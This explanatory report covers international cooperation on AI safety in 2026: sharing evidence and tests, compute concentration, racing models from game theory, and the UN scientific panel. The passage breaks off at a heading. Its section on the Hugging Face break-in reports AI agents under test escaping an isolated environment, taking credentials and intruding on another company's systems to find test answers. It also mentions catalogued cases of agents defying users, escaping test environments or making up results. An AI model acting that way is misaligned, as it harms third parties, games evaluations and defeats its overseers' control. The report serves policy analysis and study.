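# International cooperation on AI safety in 2026: the case for it and the obstacles to it

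## What is to be shared, and between whom

International cooperation on AI safety is the work that governments, companies and researchers in different countries do, jointly or in parallel, to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of that harm comes from people who misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks or design a weapon. Some may come from a system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, which researchers call loss of control. Most of the effort concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, and people use them almost everywhere.

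*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, where parties declare common aims and pursue them separately, and collaboration, where they carry out a piece of work together. The statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024 was an example of coordination. The American and British governments' testing institutes collaborated when they examined models together. The distinction matters when reading a summit communiqué, because a government can sign one without sharing anything.

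### Five things to share

Participants give up the least when they share scientific evidence. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting of AI researchers that produced a list of the research problems that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider most urgent. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as did staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, hold that much of this kind of sharing serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That is the judgement of people who favour the work, and they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. But it is easy to believe for a list of open problems, because a company can name a problem it cannot solve without giving away a solution.

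Sharing test methods and test results carries more risk, and results carry more than methods. Several governments now run an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, though the official names vary (the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). Much of their work is pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. In one pilot exercise, an international network of institutes tested models with software that two of its members had built, so that the testers had a common method. Sharing results is harder because a detailed finding on, for example, whether a model can help to make a biological weapon is itself sensitive, and a partner could leak it. Partly for that reason, Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder for rivals to cooperate on than shared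 protocols, which mostly record what everybody already knows.

An incident warning is useful only if it comes early, when the sender knows least. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, though there is no generally accepted definition. For example, a company might warn another company, or a foreign government, that an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) has got into its computers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that public incident databases draw on news articles and so miss whatever companies keep to themselves. The main deterrent is damage to the sender's reputation, since a warning often admits the sender's own failure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Chinese developers are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to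 discuss AI safety*, 2026).

Companies can also be transparent, which in this field means disclosing, to the public or only to a regulator or evaluator, what risks their models carry, how they tested them and what went wrong. They often do this through a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do if a model reaches them. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a diplomacy forum on AI safety, wrote in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading companies have set such thresholds but have no common benchmark. Outsiders therefore cannot easily compare one company's caution with another's. Governments cannot always check what these documents say, either. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that government experts mainly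 receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Binding limits are the most demanding form of cooperation because each party gives up something it could otherwise do. Miailhe gives an example from outside AI. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but two years later the Montreal Protocol turned that framework into binding rules. The most discussed AI counterpart is a coordinated slowdown, an agreed limit on how fast frontier models advance. Parties are unlikely to accept such a limit without verification, meaning some way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Proposals for verification often centre on compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could research verification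 together fairly safely. Undergoing verification is riskier, because an inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees how the owner protects the site.

This ranking is rough. A limit can be easy to accept if it forbids something neither side much wants to do, which is probably part of why the United States and China could agree in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could give up more by sharing a frank test report on a model's ability to attack power grids than by signing a vaguely worded treaty.

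### Who holds the models and the chips

The UN panel's figures show that few parties matter for the more demanding kinds of sharing. In 2025, about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States, about 15% was in China, and 10% was in all other countries combined. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13.

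An agreement on limits that included both the United States and China could thus cover about nine tenths of the largest known machines, while one that included every other country would cover only a tenth. These shares matter little for scientific evidence, because a good laboratory in a country with no large data centre can contribute as much as anyone.

The shares count only the machines that researchers know of, and they assign each machine to the country where it is located, even though a company in another country may be renting it. They may also soon be out of date, since the performance of the leading machines was doubling every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). And they probably understate China's importance in AI, since China had 15% of the computing power but about a third of the notable models.

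Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and Chinese companies release many of the strongest. Casper and colleagues estimate that these models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. After release, the developer can't monitor how people use the model or recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. If the leading American companies held back a dangerous ability and an open-weight developer did not, their restraint would delay its spread by a few months.

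Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, so a state that makes a promise about AI is largely promising what its companies will do, and it needs either the power to compel them or their consent. The United States has chosen to rely on consent. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release and expressly states that it does not impose a compulsory licence. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Beijing has more detailed rules on how companies use AI.

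Other states are weaker than these two but have some leverage. The panel says that ASML, a Dutch company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, each hold 80% or more of the world market for a step in making advanced chips. Export controls, which are government limits on selling or renting technology (here mainly AI chips) to foreign buyers, are effective at such steps. Most countries have no such leverage. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI, although the same models reach their citizens.

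Independent evaluators are research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, that examine models and how companies handle them. They own no frontier models and have no authority over anyone, so what they can find out depends on the access a developer grants them. That access became a practical question in the summer of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets online for developers around the world. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks, in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to learn how much they could do. Agents running on the models reached the internet anyway, and over the weekend of 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's fullest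 account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed them to do so. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it reported that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its infrastructure, and that it had shut the intruder out and informed law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. On 19 July, an alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's own network, and the next day OpenAI's staff connected that activity with the break-in. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the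 intrusion on its side before the two companies' teams were in touch.

OpenAI could have known sooner. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what those signs meant. OpenAI also had not applied its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning to these tests. It now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

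The intrusion at Hugging Face was deep, but the damage was small. The agents took credentials and reached internal systems, but *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes later findings from Hugging Face that the only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that none of its own customers' data was affected. Early accounts named the cloud firm Modal as another victim, but Fortune (2026) reported a correction: the agents had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured. AFP reported in November that OpenAI had acknowledged intrusions into other websites too, including an Australian government data portal.

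Accounts of the attack's scale vary. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over what it called a weekend. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), citing METR's investigation, reports that about 700 agents attacked over six days and some 1,200 agents exchanged messages. OpenAI and Hugging Face agree that OpenAI's models carried out the attack during a test and that Hugging Face detected it first.

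Outside researchers have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. But OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public has OpenAI's own account of the missed signs in May and of the week in which the company had not yet connected its models with the attack. A security firm working for OpenAI helped to check that account.

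OpenAI called the July 2026 incident a "warning shot". Whether it was a loss of control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems that come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The incident fell well short of that, since two companies stopped the agents within days. It comes much closer to meeting a looser definition, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot readily stop them.

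The international worry is easy to state. Here the attacker's developer and the victim were two companies on good terms, and they were soon investigating together. Schneier's page asks readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese company's model, and answers that it would be an international crisis. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes, doubts that Washington or Beijing would have any clear way to assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. (The White House text has "SI", for "super intelligence", where others write "AI"; the term is the administration's official name for the technology and makes no claim about its ability.)

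This was not an isolated event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which AI agents built by leading companies defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results. In October, outside researchers reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" during tests of other firms' models and found no deliberate targeting.

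### The year's main meetings

Tanner and colleagues give the dates for June and July. The dates of Donald Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping come from the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) for May, Asia Times (2026) for September (as planned in July), and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* for November. Common Dreams previewed the September week at the UN, and WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) gives the December dates.

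- February, New Delhi: AI Impact Summit, fourth in the series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023.
- 14–15 May, Beijing: Trump and Xi.
- May, Singapore: second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety.
- 15–17 June, Évian: G7 leaders, with AI executives as guests.
- 25–26 June, Washington: second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains.
- 6–7 July, Geneva: first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
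- 7–10 July, Geneva: AI for Good summit of the UN's telecommunications agency.
- 17–20 July, Shanghai: World Artificial Intelligence Conference.
- September, New York: UN General Assembly's high-level week, with a Security Council session on AI planned.
- 24 September, Washington: Trump and Xi.
- 18–19 November, Shenzhen: Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit; Trump and Xi met on the 19th.
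- 14–15 December, Miami: G20 leaders, with a fourth Trump–Xi meeting expected.

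## Why cooperation could pay, and why a party may still stay out

All these meetings rest on the idea that a government cannot protect its citizens from AI just by regulating the companies on its own soil. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this plausible, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and a hospital or ministry in another country would have had none either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an economic reason to expect more such cases. Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, and where it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a developer has less incentive to spend money on preventing it. A state can correct this at home with fines or liability law. But AI companies can generally relocate, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that national rules could therefore set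 off competition between regulators instead of making development safer.

Cooperation could also save work. A frontier model is much the same in every country, so if ten governments each test it for the same dangerous ability, the second may catch the first one's mistakes, but the last few will mostly learn what the others already knew. Conflicting rules are wasteful too. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare a world where developers must satisfy several sets of standards to one with two internets running in parallel.

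Countries could gain by cooperating on AI safety, but any one of them may still not do its share, since it may get most of the benefit without contributing.

### Three kinds of public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut anyone out. A stable climate is an example. Each country benefits whether or not it pays, so it has a reason to free ride by letting others pay. A state can tax its people to fund such goods, but no world government can tax states. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that a company bears the whole cost of its precautions, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers.

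The harm from free riding depends on how contributions combine. The economist Scott Barrett explained this in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why cooperate?* (2007). Some goods depend on total effort, such as cutting greenhouse gases, where a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. Others depend on the weakest link, as with smallpox, which was not eradicated until the last country had eliminated it. Still others need only the best single effort, such as the polio vaccines, which researchers developed in the United States and the whole world then used. Barrett was not writing about AI, so placing AI safety work in these groups is a matter of judgement.

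| Kind of good | AI safety work that fits it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Best single effort | Scientific findings, test methods, a competent test of one particular model | Nobody may gain enough to pay for it alone |
| Weakest link | Safeguards on dangerous abilities, limits on the frontier, early warning of an incident | One holdout can undo the others' work |
| Total effort | Everyday precautions, published risk reports, incident records to learn from | Each party would rather the others did more |

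Once a laboratory publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding an ability, everyone can use it. Barrett argues that one country will probably supply such a good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may be in this position for some AI safety work. Free riding does little harm in those cases. The shortfall is in work that matters mostly to countries that can't afford it. In 2000, about 10% of global medical research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Tests of how models behave in the languages of poor countries could be neglected in the same way.

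Safeguards are different, because a single open-weight release can undo the effect of everyone else's restraint, even if the developer means no harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to the "unilateralist's curse": the more people who can each take a risky step on their own judgement, the more likely it is that one of them misjudges. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a release safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. Early warnings can also depend on a single party, because often only one knows of the danger. Barrett notes that China kept the SARS outbreak secret and that the disease spread around the world within weeks.

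With a weakest-link good, once every other country has contributed, the last country's contribution delivers the whole benefit, so that country may need help more than pressure. Eradicating smallpox took about $100 million of outside assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed, partly because some poor countries lacked the means and donors gave too little. But no country gained anything by keeping smallpox, whereas an AI developer may gain a great deal by ignoring a common limit. That makes a limit on frontier AI much harder to agree on than a vaccination campaign.

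A company that monitors its AI agents properly bears the expense, while others share the benefit of a slightly lower risk of accidents. Each company is therefore tempted to leave such everyday precautions to others. Restraint by some can even encourage others to do less. For example, when one group of countries cuts pollution, its industries' costs rise and production moves elsewhere. AI work could move in the same way.

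Governments that share a confidential test report can refuse it to a country that gives nothing in return, which makes the report what economists call a club good rather than a public good in the strict sense. Excluding such countries is a fairly good remedy for free riding, but it does nothing about weak links, because a dangerous model can still come from a country outside the club.

### Caution or speed

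Limits and safeguards thus depend on whether a party would gain by ignoring them. The following example, including its numbers, was invented for this report. Two developers each choose caution or speed while competing for a prize worth 10. If they choose alike, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If only one chooses speed, it has an 80% chance and the other has a 20% chance. A disaster hurts both equally, whoever causes it. Each developer's payoff is its chance of the prize times 10, minus the chance of disaster times the loss it would suffer in a disaster.

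| Choices | Chance of disaster | Payoffs if disaster costs each side 10 | Payoffs if disaster costs each side 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 5% | 4.5 each | 3 each |
| One races | 28% | Racer 5.2, cautious side -0.8 | Racer -3.2, cautious side -9.2 |
| Both race | 30% | 2 each | -7 each |

Suppose a disaster lowers a side's payoff by 10. If its rival is cautious, a side gets 5.2 by racing and 4.5 by being cautious. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and -0.8 by being cautious. Racing is better in both cases, so both sides race and get 2, though both could have had 4.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep theirs. The payoffs have to change. A penalty for racing of more than 0.7 would make caution better against a cautious rival, and a penalty of more than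 2.8 would make it better against any rival.

If the harm from a disaster is 40, a developer does best to be cautious when its rival is cautious (3 against -3.2 for racing) and to race when its rival races (-7 against -9.2 for caution). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Even without a penalty for racing, each developer will be cautious if it puts the chance that the other is cautious above about 26%. If the harm were 20, that threshold would be 62%, so developers need less trust when the disaster would be worse. Below a harm of about 13, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and above 150, caution is better even for a developer that is sure its rival is racing.

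The technology and the odds are the same in both columns, which differ only in how bad the parties think a disaster would be. That belief determines whether diplomats have to arrange enforcement or only reassurance. The parties may also disagree with each other. If one developer puts the harm from a disaster at 10 and the other at 40, the first will race whatever the second does, so the second will race too, even though it would have preferred mutual caution. Reassurance would not help this pair, but evidence that changed the first developer's mind about the harm would. Shared research on risk could therefore matter more than its low cost suggests.

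Researchers do not agree on which game describes AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma", in which states give up checking their systems to avoid losing ground. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found that papers on the subject largely agree that competition undermines precautions, but disagree mainly on whether cooperation can be made credible and enforceable.

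The illustration leaves out the possibility that one side is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every economically relevant task. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. As the harm from losing control grows relative to the value of winning safely, the model moves from a race to a game of trust and then to a pause that both sides want. But it also includes a situation called "subversion", in which the leading state fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the trailing state sees its chance to overtake and races. Reassuring the leader would not help, because it is right to expect its rival to race.

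Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence for this is weaker than their model, because it includes open letters and opinion polls, while the model depends on what governments believe. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

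### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model that gives a reason to doubt the value of openness, which most people who favour cooperation also support. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum, then picks a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team.

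In this model, a safe win is worth 1. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Less enmity always makes the race safer. A wider range of capabilities does too, because skill then decides more of the race and a team gains less by cutting corners. When skill hardly matters, the only stable outcome is for no team to take any precautions.

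Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a disaster probability of 0 if the teams know no capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. At this level of enmity its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. More teams usually raise the risk too. With five teams that know no capabilities, the probability is 60% instead of 0.

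In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but full openness is not always the most dangerous condition. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when each knows only its own capability, and 67% when each knows everyone's.

This is a real argument against teams publishing their progress, but a poor one against reporting accidents or test methods, because the model only includes information about capability. The model's teams also choose only once and can't react to each other or strike a deal. The authors suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous outcome, but concede in a footnote that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

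Openness looks much better in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where the competitors can react. Two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep to the pace of safety knowledge, which they call pacing.

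Much as in the illustration, there are three cases, which depend on the effective hazard (roughly, the danger built up by racing, expressed as one constant rate). If the hazard is below (1 - *g*)(*α* - *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. Between that value and (1 - *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable. Above it, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down, because a rival that expects a race will use the time to catch up. Safety research makes models safer, and by speeding up progress in safety knowledge it also widens the range in which pacing can last.

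Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as happens when companies use their best models internally before releasing them. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before the other responds. At moderate risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, while at high risk it lasts however long the delay is. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a bleaker outcome for firms that can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped. When the risk is high, each would stop if the other did, and the result is a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give way first.

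The two sets of results are compatible. News that a rival is close behind tempts a developer to rush if the two have no agreement, but if they have one, the developer needs that news to check whether the agreement is holding. It would therefore be sensible to disclose capabilities as part of a deal on how to respond to them, and to treat accident reports separately. The proposal to place inspectors inside rival companies depends on whether outsiders could detect cheating in practice.

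### Companies, states and the means of enforcement

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, ask what would make developers cooperate on safety while still competing in other ways. The answer comes from comparing the expected value of caution with that of speed, as in the illustration. A developer is more likely to be careful the more it trusts the others to be careful, the more everyone gains from shared care, and the more everyone loses from shared carelessness. It also helps if a careful developer loses little when others cheat, and if those who cheat gain little. Most practical measures change one or more of these five factors. For example, making companies liable for accidents reduces what they can gain by cheating.

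The paper also discusses why drug companies, which are in a hurry too, don't compete by dropping their safety tests. The most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for whoever sells them. These pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and a large enough accident could do more damage than any company could pay for. Companies share an interest in avoiding an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, since the public would probably blame the whole industry. But each company would still prefer its competitors to pay for preventing one.

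Askell and colleagues compare two attempts at industry self-regulation: the American nuclear operators' institute, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also have a reason to cooperate, since one that cheats can expect retaliation. That deterrent would weaken if AI advanced so suddenly that the leader no longer needed anyone's goodwill. Companies would have less reason to cheat if latecomers did about as well as pioneers, as they have in many markets.

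Emery-Xu and colleagues classify possible arrangements between states by who enforces the rules (professions and companies, national governments or an international body) and when the rules apply (while developers build the technology, while it spreads or when people use it). Professional norms can be enough to solve a coordination problem. For example, biologists halted research on recombinant DNA until they met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety guidelines for it. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody must be able to reward and punish. They think AI is more likely to present a prisoner's dilemma because it has military uses.

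The historical record is discouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The one multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent is a non-proliferation regime like the one for nuclear weapons, in which a few powers keep the technology and help others use it peacefully in return for their promise not to acquire it. The researchers leave open whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a single international monopoly would suit AI best. AI offers some more hope because companies, not armies, have led its development. States often break treaties without much consequence, but even a country with no leading AI company can fine a multinational billions of dollars.

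Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a state will accept limits more readily when it is unsure whether it would win a race, and that its interest fades as it grows confident of winning. Roussel and colleagues find that rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Both can be right, because nearly level rivals have the most to gain from an enforced limit but also the least reason to rely on one that nobody enforces.

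International agreements usually fail at enforcement. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, concludes that states find it fairly easy to coordinate and hard to enforce cooperation. One reason, given in his earlier chapter, is that a threat deters cheating only if it would hurt the cheater and the others would carry it out. In an agreement between two countries, each can answer the other's cheating by cheating too, and would want to. In a large group, countries that abandon the agreement to punish one member mostly hurt themselves, which is why others went ahead with the Kyoto climate protocol after the United States had stayed out. On this reasoning, it helps that frontier AI is concentrated in two countries, at least for agreements that limit the frontier.

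### The case against shared rules

Opponents of shared rules most often say that whoever accepts them will fall behind. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". If a country is better off racing whatever its rival does, this objection is correct, and it applies equally to a treaty that the rival secretly breaks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a country can sign an agreement and continue development through classified programmes or private companies. Even a country that signs in good faith may later change course. A 2023 American order required companies that build powerful models to share safety details with the government, but the requirement ended when the administration changed.

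*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that this treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental task people can.) A country that races makes its opponent more likely to race, and it may overestimate how much a lead would benefit it. This argument is persuasive only if the opponent has not yet decided whether to race.

A narrower reply is that many kinds of cooperation don't reduce a party's lead. Amir (2026), in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, thinks that a coordinated pause will fail for lack of trust, but supports restraints that benefit each side whatever the other does. Examples are a crisis line for when an automated system raises a false alarm and a rule that a person must authorise any use of lethal force. The crisis line seems to fit that description. The rule on lethal force fits less well, because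 a military whose weapons need permission to fire may lose to one whose weapons don't. The fear of losing a lead is therefore a strong objection to a slowdown but a weak one to a crisis line.

Secrecy is a more awkward problem. Inspection can make a hacking tool less useful, unlike a stock of artillery shells, because the tool depends on the enemy not knowing about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to resist inspection of such tools, as they have before. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also advance a model's capabilities or need advanced capabilities to work, so a government that shares them may help a competitor. The usual answer is to share less, for example by sharing a test method without the results, or by giving the results to a regulator who keeps them confidential. But under any arrangement, the less a party reveals, the more the others must take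 its word.

An agreement could also lock in the wrong rule. Regulators who act early don't yet know the risks, while those who wait find that people already have the technology and are less willing to obey, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Bad standards can also last. Barrett gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which some economists think is inferior but which survives because everyone has learned it. An international standard might be even harder to correct, since many governments would have to agree on the change. Askell and colleagues add that badly designed regulation can increase the risk to the public.

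If countries delay, companies will settle on some common practice anyway, and it may be a poor one. The Asilomar halt was temporary from the beginning, and the guidelines that followed let the research go ahead. Countries do not need identical laws, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that they need to watch for gaps between their rules when AI is developed and used across borders. These points favour starting with common definitions and reporting, which are easy to revise, and setting technical limits once the tests behind them are better.

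Critics also suspect that established companies want rules to keep out newcomers. An audit that is a minor expense for a large company can put a start-up out of business, and a joint slowdown by the leading firms would partly resemble a cartel restricting output. Askell and colleagues answer that competition law exists to protect competition that benefits the public, such as a price war, whereas a race to cut precautions harms the public. Companies can agree on a minimum of safety and compete on everything else. This argument supports cooperation in principle, but it doesn't establish whether a particular rule is meant to improve safety or to exclude competitors. Two reasonable precautions are to have public authorities set the limits and to exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier.

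Rival states can capture rules too. A government that helps write the rules can delay any that would constrain its own companies, or press for definitions that fit their products. Leaving rivals out avoids this, but then the rules do not bind the developers whom the members may fear most. A club of like-minded countries can still do useful work on early warnings and technical standards. It cannot do enough to limit frontier AI development, so the members would have to accept the rival's influence or do without a limit.

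Countries with no leading developers have reason to hold back because they could end up paying for safety requirements that others wrote, for risks that others created. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that such requirements could slow the use of AI to reduce poverty. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer faced a similar imbalance, since rich countries stood to gain most from it. Its members agreed in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra compliance costs, and they restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

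## The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue

Countries with no leading AI developer have the most say in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included a promise to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments. The Assembly set out the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that the United States, later the main opponent of both bodies, did not insist on one.

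The resolution assigns science and politics to separate bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and writes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may inform decisions but not recommend them. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of at most two days in which governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. The panel presents its report there, and the two ambassadors who chair the meeting write a summary afterwards. Neither body may deal with military AI. Neither has its own budget, so both rely on existing UN staff and on donors.

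### Forty members and a contested vote

Governments disagreed from the start about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the compromise resolution, the Secretary-General held an open call, took governments' nominations into account and proposed 40 people, whom the Assembly appointed for three years. No more than two could have the same nationality or the same employer, and candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest.

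More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

The Assembly voted on the appointment on 12 February 2026, and this time the United States requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved it 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

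According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection exaggerates what the panel can do, since it has no power to regulate. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what might come next, because governments that accept a common account of the risks may find it harder to refuse common rules. It also fits what Emery-Xu and colleagues expect of a state confident of winning a race.

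Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee because, its delegate said, the expert had close links with Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Critics returned to that request five months later.

### The first report

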